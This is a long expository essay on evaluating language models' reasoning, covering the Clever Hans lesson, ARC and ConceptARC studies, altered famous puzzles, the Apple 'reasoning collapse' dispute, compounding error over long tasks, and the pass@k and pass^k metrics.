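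Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes how the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found the explanation in 1907. In his tests, Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer and when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been watching people's faces, which changed slightly when he reached the right number of taps. Pfungst couldn't prevent these changes in his own face even when he tried.

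Asking Hans another thousand questions in the usual way would only have produced more right answers. Pfungst had to guess how else the horse might be getting them, and then make that method unavailable. Treating a model's success as a lower bound on its capability assumes that the model used the tested skill, so that assumption needs the same check.

A model can pass a test without the tested skill in three main ways. It can recall the answer because the item, or something close to it, was in its training data. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati uses the term "approximate retrieval" for when a model assembles an answer from similar questions. A model can also use a shortcut, a feature of the items that happens to go with the right answer, as people's faces did for Hans. If the correct option in a multiple-choice test is usually the longest, a model can score well without understanding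 the questions. Finally, developers may have trained the model on items from the test's own generator. The test items are then still new to the model, but it may have learned a method that works only on items of that kind.

A model that passes in one of these ways may still have the skill. Someone who remembers that 17 × 24 is 408 may also know how to multiply. Showing that a model recalled an answer therefore means the pass is not evidence of the skill, but it doesn't show that the model lacks it.

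### ARC since 2024

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles so that memory would be of little use. In 2024, a contest offered $600,000 for a program that could solve more than 85% of a private set of 100 puzzles, and the best entry solved about 54%. Soon afterwards, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5% on a different set of 100 unpublished puzzles, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle. People had averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set. Several teams have also checked how models solve the puzzles.

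The later editions followed a similar course. On ARC-AGI-2, the winner of the *ARC Prize 2025* contest scored 24.0%, and Frieder's entry later reached about 87% on the public leaderboard. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is the set of games with unexplained rules. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap between frontier models* gives early scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% even with the standard harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now also accepts results from a second harness, which preserves a model's reasoning and condenses long conversations.

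o3 probably didn't get its score through simple recall, because the 100 puzzles were new. But this protection weakens as puzzles are used. The *ARC Prize 2025* report warns that the 120 "semi-private" puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 have passed through companies' commercial systems and could have leaked, and it uses another 120 that are fully private for final scores. Keeping puzzles secret also doesn't rule out shortcuts, which may work on both public and private puzzles.

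### Asking for the rule as well as the grid

To look for shortcuts, researchers used ConceptARC, a simpler set of ARC-style puzzles with 480 test items, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) reports that people got 91% of them right and GPT-4 got 25%.

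In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025, accepted for NeurIPS 2026), Beger, Yi and colleagues gave the items to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models received each grid as rows of digits, one digit per colour, and had to produce the output grid and state the rule in words. The team compared these rules with rules people had written in an earlier study after seeing the grids as pictures. On first attempts, o3 got up to 77% of the grids right and people got 73%.

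The team then sorted the rules into three groups: those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the demonstrations in some unintended way, and those that didn't fit them. In one puzzle, the input is a row of colours and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the colours that occur least often and pick the one with the second-smallest code number. This gave the right grid, even though the code numbers are assigned to colours arbitrarily.

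When o3 and Gemini produced a correct grid, the rule they stated was unintended or wrong about 27% of the time, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. In Mitchell's summary, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time and people about 90%.

The 90% figure for humans is less certain than it looks because it leaves out about 19% of the rules that accompanied people's correct grids, which were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those people had used unintended rules, the human figure would be about 74%, no better than o3's. That is an extreme assumption, but the real gap could well be smaller than 20 points. Judging the rules also took some interpretation, and in a check on 192 of them, pairs of annotators agreed 85% of the time.

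A stated rule might also have little to do with how a model found its answer. The team therefore checked whether each rule described the grid that came with it. For text inputs, it did in 92 to 98% of cases, including those where the grid was wrong. A match on a correct grid doesn't show which rule the model used, because the intended rule and an unintended one can both describe that grid. A match on a wrong grid is better evidence, because a model that makes exactly the mistake its stated rule would produce has probably followed that rule.

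When the team ran 48 puzzles three times each, a model's rule fell into the same group all three times in only about 55% of cases. The results therefore describe the models' general tendencies rather than a fixed method for each puzzle.

### When a different rule is still a good one

A few demonstrations nearly always fit more than one rule, and a model cannot tell from a grid of digits that their numerical order is irrelevant. People might also notice the order if they saw digits instead of colours, though nobody has tested this. The puzzle designer's rule therefore needs some justification for counting as the right one.

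Beger and colleagues agree that using an unintended rule is not a mistake if the rule fits. They question whether high scores on these digit grids show humanlike abstraction, and the rule a model uses matters for that question. It matters much less if the claim is only that a model can find some workable rule from three examples.

For most practical purposes, the important difference between rules is whether they keep working when incidental details change. In another ConceptARC puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size and then by colour code, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the demonstrations but gave the wrong grid for the test input.

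The team tried one such change on the ARC puzzles, replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&". Over two runs, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77–81% to 63–67% on ARC-AGI-1 and from about 23% to 13–17% on ARC-AGI-2. The team suggests that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model too closely to the digits. But strings of punctuation may also be harder for a model to read, in which case the drop would reflect an auxiliary demand rather than a shortcut. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would separate the two explanations, because it keeps the familiar digits and breaks only the rules that depend on the digits' order.

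*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the rule a model infers keeps working across inputs. Its generator produced 1,600 new ConceptARC-style puzzles, each with three demonstrations and ten test inputs. The best of eight open models, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one input in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Errors in copying out a grid probably account for some of the failures, but a partly correct rule would produce the same pattern.

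The eight models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new puzzles. Contamination could explain part of the gap, because the original puzzles have been public since 2023. The new puzzles may also be harder. In the counting puzzles, for example, models must now give the answer as coloured stripes laid over the grid, whereas the answer in the originals was usually a separate bar. The models' ranking stayed much the same, which would be a little surprising if some had memorised far more of the originals than others.

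### Using one rule in several ways

Someone who understands a rule can usually do more with it than apply it once. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) gave five models the demonstrations from an ARC puzzle and set them five further tasks, each in a fresh conversation. The models had to write a program for the rule, judge whether new pairs of grids followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work back from an output to a possible input.

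GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the right output grid for 84 to 89% of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, MiniMax M2.5 for 73% and Kimi K2.5 for 63%. But the models passed all five further tasks on only 21 to 58% of the puzzles.

Much of that drop is to be expected, since a model with an 85% chance of passing each of five unrelated tasks would pass all five only 44% of the time. To allow for this, the team retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had originally passed every task. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given each of the five tasks once, and in 20.2% when given a single task five times. Without the task of inventing a pair, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. On these puzzles, most failures look like ordinary unreliability, and only a small part suggests that GPT-5.4 could apply a rule without understanding it.

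The team also reports that when a model wrote a correct program for a puzzle but failed another task on the same puzzle, its answer on that task agreed with the program only 21% of the time. This adds little, because a wrong answer will nearly always disagree with a correct program.

No model passed all five tasks on more than 8% of 50 new handmade puzzles. The models also produced fewer correct output grids, so these puzzles were probably harder as well as unfamiliar. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on most measures, although it used many more tokens than the others. Anthropic had reportedly trained it on public ARC puzzles, but if its score on those had come mainly from memory, it would probably have fallen behind the other models on the new ones.

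### Altering familiar items

Pfungst changed one thing about the situation and checked whether Hans still succeeded. Testers can do the same with well-known questions. For example, if *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *bcd* change to? The usual answer is *bce*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Suppose the question comes with a made-up alphabet in which *e* and *m* have swapped places. The answer becomes *bcm*, and a model that relies on the ordinary alphabet will get it wrong.

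A 2023 study found that GPT-3 matched or surpassed people on several tests of analogy, including letter problems like this one. Martha Lewis and Mitchell then tried alphabets with some letters out of order and alphabets made of symbols. According to Mitchell, people did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse. Those models are now several generations old.

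In 2024, *GSM-Symbolic* changed the numbers in school mathematics problems and added irrelevant details, and the models' scores fell. Small drops in such studies can easily be chance. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, its score on 100 problems will typically vary by about three points in either direction. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, so even a real drop doesn't prove that the model had memorised the originals.

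Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, avoided that second problem by making the altered items easier. They changed a few words or numbers in each of 97 famous puzzles so that the answer became obvious. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, but proving it takes some ingenuity. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, and the answer is plainly yes, because the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

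On the full set, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 75% on the originals to 20% on the easy versions, and o3's from 88% to 74%. For 64 of the puzzles, the team also wrote versions of the easy puzzle with the same logic in a new setting. The chameleons, for instance, became football fans who change teams. The scores on those 64 were:

| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version, new setting |
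|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All the models did better in the new setting, so the familiar wording must have caused some of the failures. Annotators also found signs of this in the written solutions. Of o1's 97 answers, 22 were wrong and gave almost exactly the solution to the original puzzle. On the chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered "yes" but used the remainder argument from the original puzzle and never mentioned pairing off.

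These results show that memory influenced the models' answers, but they don't show that the models couldn't reason. A model that fails the puzzle when it is about chameleons but solves it when it is about football fans can evidently do the reasoning. It might also have treated the altered numbers as a typo and answered the famous puzzle instead. That would still be a fault, because people rely on the model to read questions as written.

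*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) presents 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The leading models were nearly perfect on the originals, but on the variants o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. In one of the original riddles, a dog crosses a river without getting wet because the river is frozen. In the variant, the day is hot and rainy, and the dog doesn't wet its fur because it is bald. Riddles like this can have more than one defensible answer, and the researchers rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants to narrow the choice. Some of the remaining errors may therefore be due more to ambiguous questions than to weaknesses in the models.

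Neither study includes a model released after mid-2025, so neither shows whether the newest models still fail in this way. Within the studies, newer models tend to have smaller gaps. GPT-4o lost 56 points on the easy versions of the famous puzzles, while o3 lost 13. On the 64 puzzles in the table, o3 had no gap.

### When the generator becomes training material

A program that can produce any number of test items with checked answers can also produce training problems. Developers can reward a model for each correct answer, and the REASONING GYM library exists largely for this purpose. Several teams have written programs that generate new examples of ARC puzzles. After such training, a model's score on fresh items from the same generator should rise, but the model may not have gained anything it can use elsewhere.

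Mondorf and colleagues show how far a score can rise this way. They trained VARC, a small network with 18 million parameters, on the three demonstrations for each of their 1,600 puzzles, and it solved 18% of the test inputs. They then used the generator to increase the demonstrations to 24 per puzzle and trained the network again. This time it solved 77% of the same inputs, and all ten inputs in 58% of the puzzles. Qwen3.5-27B, which is about 1,500 times larger, had solved 63% of the inputs, and all ten in 23% of the puzzles.

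This doesn't make VARC the better reasoner. It had 24 examples and a long period of training, so it no longer had to work out a rule from three examples, which is what ARC-style puzzles are supposed to test. It also learns a separate set of numbers to represent each puzzle, so it needs further training before it can attempt a new puzzle.

Training on a generator can even fail to carry over to other items from the same small language. Lake and Baroni's networks learned SCAN commands almost perfectly, but nearly always failed when the test used "jump" in combinations they hadn't seen in training. GPT-5.2's lower scores when symbols replaced digits may be a milder case of the same failure, if practice on ARC puzzles caused the drop.

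There is also evidence that some of the benefit of training transfers. OpenAI had reportedly trained o3 on public ARC puzzles, but the model scored 87.5% on unpublished puzzles with their own rules, so any benefit from that training extended beyond the puzzles it contained. Stojanovski and colleagues reported that training small models on some of REASONING GYM's subjects also improved their results in other subjects and on outside mathematics tests.

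Mondorf and colleagues also compared the numbers VARC had learned for different puzzles. In 86% of comparisons, a puzzle's numbers were closer to those of a puzzle that used the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, than to those of one that used a different operation. Chance would give 50%. This suggests that even a network trained only on this generator had picked up something that many of the puzzles have in common. The team hasn't yet shown that VARC uses this structure to find its answers.

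Training can raise scores on outside tests by teaching a model something new or by bringing out a skill it already had, as it did with Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models. Either kind of gain is useful to someone who wants a better model. But if training only brought out an existing skill, the low score before training was a failure of elicitation, and more training on the generator's tasks may add little once the model is using that skill.

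To measure transfer, a developer can test a model before and after training, using tasks that require the target skill but look different from the training tasks and come from a different generator. An outside tester who sees only the finished model has no earlier score for comparison. If the developer may have trained the model on a public generator, a high score on that generator's tasks supports little more than a lower bound on the model's ability with that kind of item.

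## Puzzles of growing size and the dispute over reasoning collapse

A tester with a puzzle generator can keep enlarging a puzzle until a model stops solving it. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple did this with four puzzles in June 2025 and concluded that reasoning models fail to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise. *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered the paper. A reply that its author later called satire soon followed, and then a revision and several new experiments, which together test most of the premises needed to infer from a model's failure that it lacks an ability.

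### Apple's experiment

Besides the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, the team used Checker Jumping and Blocks World. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces face each other in a row with one empty space between them, and must swap sides by sliding or jumping forwards. With *n* pieces of each colour, this takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 24 for four of each. In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks to match a target.

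The team analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. To see what long chains of thought contribute, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking switched on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which answers without that kind of thinking. On small puzzles, the non-thinking models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the thinking models did better. On large ones, both failed almost every time. The original paper described accuracy as "collapsing to zero" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Did Apple researchers overstate “The Illusion of Thinking” in reasoning models*, 2025), but the revised version has "near-zero". The revised wording is safer because 25 failures in a row don't rule out an occasional success.

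As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought, but near the size where their accuracy collapsed they began to write shorter ones, mostly while still far below the 64,000-token limit. The team saw this as a limit on how much extra thinking can help. They then put the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same size.

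Claude's chains of thought contained trial solutions, which the simulator could also check. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then went on exploring wrong ones. On harder puzzles, it found the correct solution late, and past the point of collapse it found none.

### The reply and its errors

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued within days that the collapse came from the design of the test. Claude Opus wrote most of the reply. The most damaging point was that some River Crossing items had no solution, because six or more actor–agent pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three. A model scored zero on these items whatever it wrote.

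Another objection was that some solutions were too long for the models to write out. At roughly ten tokens per move, the full solution for twelve disks takes about 41,000 tokens. The one for thirteen takes about 82,000, which is over the limit, so no model could have written it out. But most models collapsed before nine disks, and even the nine-disk solution needs only about 5,000 tokens.

An earlier version of the reply obscured this gap by assuming that models write out the complete list of moves again at every step of their reasoning, which would put the limit at six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this. That version also stated five tokens per move but used ten in its formulas. The corrected reply suggests instead that models choose to stop early, and cites a replication in which a model broke off "to avoid making this too long".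 Stopping early could explain an unfinished list, but not a wrong move in the middle of one.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials. This is weak evidence against Apple's conclusion, because the program is a textbook exercise that a model could write from memory without carrying out any of the 32,767 moves.

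Lawsen later described the reply as "obvious satire" that people had taken seriously, and wrote that he had "messed up", in a post quoted in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025). The Decoder reports that he never meant it as a genuine rebuttal. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, defended Apple's side and dismissed the reply as an "error-ridden joke". The reply's token estimate deserved that criticism, but its point about River Crossing is a mathematical fact, regardless of what Lawsen intended.

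Lawrence Chan wrote a more serious critique, *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, after reproducing some of Apple's results. In a passage The Decoder quotes, Chan asks why the discussion should cover only the language model when even ordinary chatbots pair it with tools such as a code interpreter.

### What Apple changed and what it defended

In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. These River Crossing puzzles were impossible with the three-person boat they had used. They explain that a four-person boat would be the right size but would change the puzzles' structure.

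Their main defence, which answers the objection about token limits, is that the models failed long before they ran out of tokens. In River Crossing, most models collapsed at three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. In the Tower of Hanoi, the first wrong move typically came at around the 40th of 255 moves with eight disks, and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten.

Some critics had blamed the collapse on random sampling. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so a long answer gives it more chances to pick badly. The team therefore reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose the most probable token. The model then collapsed at eight disks, whereas with random sampling it had solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. Randomness was evidently not the cause, but small errors could still have accumulated, because the most probable token can also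 be wrong.

The team defends its ban on tools by comparing itself to a mathematics teacher who forbids software in an integration exam to find out whether students understand the method. That is a fair reason, but the ban means the result applies only to models working without tools.

### A replication with solvable puzzles

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts in each setting. For River Crossing, they used only solvable items. Any number of pairs can cross with a boat for four, but at most five pairs can cross with a boat for three, and at most three with a boat for two.

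Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. It also had little trouble with three pairs and a boat that held two, an 11-crossing puzzle that most of the models Apple tested had failed. The early failures that Apple fell back on were real, but they didn't extend to another reasoning model from the same year. Gemini did worst with four and five pairs and a boat that held three.

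To test whether long answers were the problem in the Tower of Hanoi, the team asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the resulting position. Gemini still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with four or more disks, often making legal moves back and forth without progress.

This is better evidence against the length explanation than anything in the original paper, because every answer was short. When one model worked alone, its average number of tokens per request also fell on the largest puzzles, so the prospect of a long answer cannot be the only reason models think less. However, each prompt gave a position without the earlier moves, so the model had to work out again where it was in the procedure, which may be harder than continuing its own list. Ten failures in ten attempts are also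 consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%.

### Why a larger puzzle is not always a harder one

Any number of pairs can cross in a boat for four by repeating one routine, in which two complete pairs cross and one pair rows back. Nobody is separated from their own agent, so the safety rule can't be broken. For 100 pairs, the model repeats this routine 98 times and makes one last crossing, for a total of 197 crossings. A boat for three can't hold two complete pairs, so some pairs have to split up, and the model must check who is left with whom on both banks and in the boat.

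Dellibarda Varela and colleagues plausibly attribute the difficulty of five pairs to the small number of valid routes. They also suggest that six or more pairs with the same boat would be easier, but that contradicts their own rule for which puzzles can be solved.

In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, but one simple rule covers them all. The smallest disk moves every other turn, always to the next peg in the same direction, and on the turns in between there is only one legal move that doesn't involve it. Whether the number of disks is odd or even decides the direction. A ten-disk puzzle therefore mostly tests whether a model can apply this rule for 1,023 moves without a mistake.

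Instructions can also change a puzzle's difficulty. In Blocks World, Apple asked models for the shortest solution, but its checker accepted any valid one. As Lawsen points out, a fairly short solution is quick to find, but no known method for finding the shortest one stays fast as the puzzle grows. A model that followed the prompt therefore attempted a much harder task than the one Apple scored.

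Shojaee and colleagues warn against comparing sizes across puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that its training data included few large River Crossing puzzles.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the answer. It completes two steps with probability *p* × *p*, and *t* steps with probability *pᵗ*. The horizon length is the number of steps at which this falls to a chosen success rate, usually one half:

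*pᵗ* = 0.5, so *t* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

| Accuracy per step | Horizon length at one half | Largest Tower of Hanoi within it | Chance of solving ten disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 6 disks (63 moves) | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 9 disks (511 moves) | 36% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 12 disks (4,095 moves) | 90% |

An improvement from 99% to 99.9% hardly shows on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times longer. The formula also produces an apparent collapse. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per move would solve five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28%, eight disks 8% and nine disks less than 1%. A sudden drop on a graph of accuracy against disks is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model has reached a point where it can no longer reason.

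The calculation assumes that every step has the same chance of success, independently of the others, and that the model never corrects a mistake. If errors become more frequent as the answer gets longer, the true horizon is shorter than the formula gives, and if the model can notice and repair its errors, the horizon is longer.

Apple's results don't fit a constant error rate per move. At a constant rate, a model that solves five-disk puzzles 95% of the time would solve eight-disk puzzles about 66% of the time and ten-disk puzzles 18%. The reported collapse is much steeper, so the models must have made more errors per move on the larger puzzles, or given up on them.

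Averages over several models can mislead in the opposite direction. Panda and colleagues found that average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. A constant error rate per step that fitted the 63% figure would predict about 0.02% at 95 steps. The stronger models presumably made far fewer errors and kept the average up.

### Testing execution without planning

A model that fails at the Tower of Hanoi may lack a correct plan, or it may have one and make a mistake while carrying it out. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call the first a failure of planning and the second a failure of execution. They argue that the models in Apple's study evidently had a correct plan, since they followed it for many moves before going wrong.

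Their own task requires no planning, because it gives the model both the plan and the facts it needs. The facts are a list in the prompt of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. The plan is the one or more words from that list that the model receives in every turn. The model looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. If "river" is 52 and "table" is −14, the total after those two words is 38.

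With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the smallest of the models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having gotten every total right. Larger models kept their totals correct for considerably more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, contrary to the first assumption in the formula. To find out why, the team edited the models' earlier answers. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the team inserted, the worse the models did on the next step, even though the team scored only whether they had added the new number correctly to the previous total. The team calls this self-conditioning.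 A language model learns to continue text in the way it began, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

Thinking removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The team suggests that reinforcement learning may have directed the models towards getting the answer right, or that the models may have worked out each turn afresh because their earlier chains of thought were no longer in the conversation. Deleting the history also helped models that don't think.

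The team then gave models many words at once and measured how many words' values they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even very large models managed no more than six. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps, and its accuracy would not fall to 50% until well over 6,000 steps. But numbers can be added in any order, as the team acknowledges, so a model could split this task into separate groups, whereas the moves in the Tower of Hanoi have to be made in sequence.

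### Which part of execution fails

Even a simple step can involve several skills. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) scores them separately. Qwen3-8B, a small model run with thinking switched off, processes a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it writes a running count, copies a code, adds two numbers and copies a random token. If the code has already appeared, it has to report a duplicate instead.

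In 20 runs the model never got the count wrong, and its mistakes in copying codes and adding stayed below about 0.5% per step. Errors in spotting duplicates rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The model still recognised codes from 5 or 40 records earlier as well as before, but it often missed those from 150 or 300 records earlier and began to report duplicates that weren't there. An overall success rate would have shown all this as a single decline.

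The model's count was easier to disrupt than it had seemed. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs. A list of the codes already seen, which was meant to help, had the same effect. In another experiment, Serval raised the count in one of the model's answers by ten, and the model continued from the wrong number in every run. A reminder of the correct count before each record corrected the error within two steps. The model was apparently adding one to whatever number it had last written.

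These results come from one small model, and thinking might remove some of the effects, as it did for self-conditioning. But they show that the accuracy *p* in the formula depends on the kind of step and the rest of the text, so we can't simply apply a horizon measured on one task to another.

### A million moves without an error

If a growing record of earlier steps causes mistakes, one remedy is to remove it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

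Their system sends the model a separate request for every move. Each request contains the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The system collects answers until one is three votes ahead of any other. It discards answers that are too long or badly formatted, because these are more often wrong. In the team's tests, the error rate was about one in 1,000 for short answers and about one in ten for answers longer than roughly 700 tokens.

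If each vote is right with probability *p* and all wrong votes agree on one alternative, the correct answer wins by *k* votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ).

With 99.9% accuracy per move and no voting, a model has practically no chance of completing a million moves. If an answer must lead by two votes to be accepted, the chance is about 35%, and with a lead of three it is 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even a much longer task would need only slightly more votes per move.

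This calculation assumes that the votes are independent. In practice, the model repeatedly made errors at some positions, and one position took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspect answers reduced this problem. If the model's most frequent answer at a position had been wrong, more votes would not have corrected it.

Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks. That suggests individual moves don't get harder in a larger puzzle, and that the models Apple tested went wrong because they had to produce the whole sequence in one go. Supplying the strategy can't explain the different results, since Apple's team also did that without success.

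Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at eight disks when it worked a few moves at a time. A model that made one error in 1,000 moves would complete the required 255 moves about 77% of the time, even without voting. Gemini probably lacked something that the million-move prompts contained, such as the strategy or the previous move, which may explain its failure.

The million-move result provides little evidence about planning ability, because people chose the strategy and divided up the work. A short ordinary program could also solve the puzzle with very little computation, but the team was testing how reliable a system built from language models can be.

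### Newer models on the same puzzles

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles with five or more levels of difficulty. On the Tower of Hanoi, all six solved the first two levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. On River Crossing, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro were reliable at every level, while the others often failed from the second level on. GPT-5 Pro was by far the best at finding true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, and only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the hardest Rubik's Cube level.

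The team expects a model that really reasons to get worse gradually, and treats abrupt drops as a sign of pattern matching. But their paper also gives the formula for compounding error, which shows that a small constant error rate can produce abrupt drops. They also counted an answer as a collapse if the model reached its token limit before finishing, and they didn't raise that limit for the harder levels. Some of their collapses may therefore have the same cause critics proposed for Apple's.

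The differences between the models are more informative. All six failed the fifth level of a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs, but on several other puzzles they failed at different levels, and a model that led on one puzzle could fail early on another. Newer models have since appeared, so these results don't show what levels the best systems of December 2026 can reach.

### Which bounds the results support

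| Study | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues | The reasoning models tested rarely solve more than about eight disks in one answer without tools | Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solves five disks |
| Lawsen | None | Several models can write a program that solves 15 disks, on few trials |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely solves eight disks a few moves at a time with these prompts | It takes 100 pairs across in a boat for four |
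| Sinha and colleagues | Qwen3-32B without thinking usually makes an error within 15 turns | GPT-5 adds 2,176 listed numbers in one answer, at least 80% of the time |
| Serval | Qwen3-8B without thinking loses count when irrelevant text comes before each record | It keeps count for 400 records without such text |
| Meyerson and colleagues | None | GPT-4.1 mini carries out over a million moves, given a strategy, single-move requests and voting |
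| Utsho and colleagues | Four of six models fail the fourth Tower of Hanoi level within the token limit | Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stay reliable on River Crossing |

With the impossible puzzles excluded, Apple's measurements still give an upper bound on performance under the stated conditions. They don't support the claim of a fundamental limit on reasoning, because a weaker model completed a far longer version of the same puzzle under different conditions.

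Whether the models could plan is a separate question. Large Tower of Hanoi puzzles test this poorly because the method is famous and every move follows one rule. The river-crossing puzzle with five pairs and a three-person boat is a better test because it takes only around a dozen crossings, so compounding error matters little, and the routine that works for a larger boat doesn't apply. Gemini 2.5 Pro's low success rate on this puzzle is the best evidence of a planning weakness in the dispute, though it comes from ten attempts by one model from 2025.

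## Solving a task once and solving it every time

With random sampling, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles in Apple's experiment. Whether that means it "can" solve eight disks depends on what the tester wants to know. A model with that success rate would solve the puzzle at least once in ten attempts about 87% of the time, so it can solve eight disks at its best, but someone who needs a correct solution every time can't rely on it.

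### pass@k and pass^k

The usual measure of best performance is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at an item succeeds. It comes from tests of code generation, where a program can check every attempt and keep one that works. The corresponding measure of reliability is pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced it for work such as customer service, where an agent has to be consistent. When *k* is 1, both measures equal ordinary accuracy. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many studies report only pass@1, often from a single run.

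If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k = *pᵏ*.

A model that succeeds on 95% of attempts will succeed at least once in four attempts 99.999% of the time, but on all four only 81% of the time. At the same rate, a model running a monthly payroll would get through a year without a mistake only 54% of the time.

Testers estimate both figures from a limited number of attempts. If *c* of *n* attempts are right, they consider every way of choosing *k* of the *n*. The estimate of pass@*k* is the share of those choices that contain at least one success, and the estimate of pass^*k* is the share that contain only successes. For example, there are 15 ways to choose four attempts from six. If five of the six are right, all 15 choices contain a success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 100%. Only five of the choices leave out the failed attempt,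 so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%.

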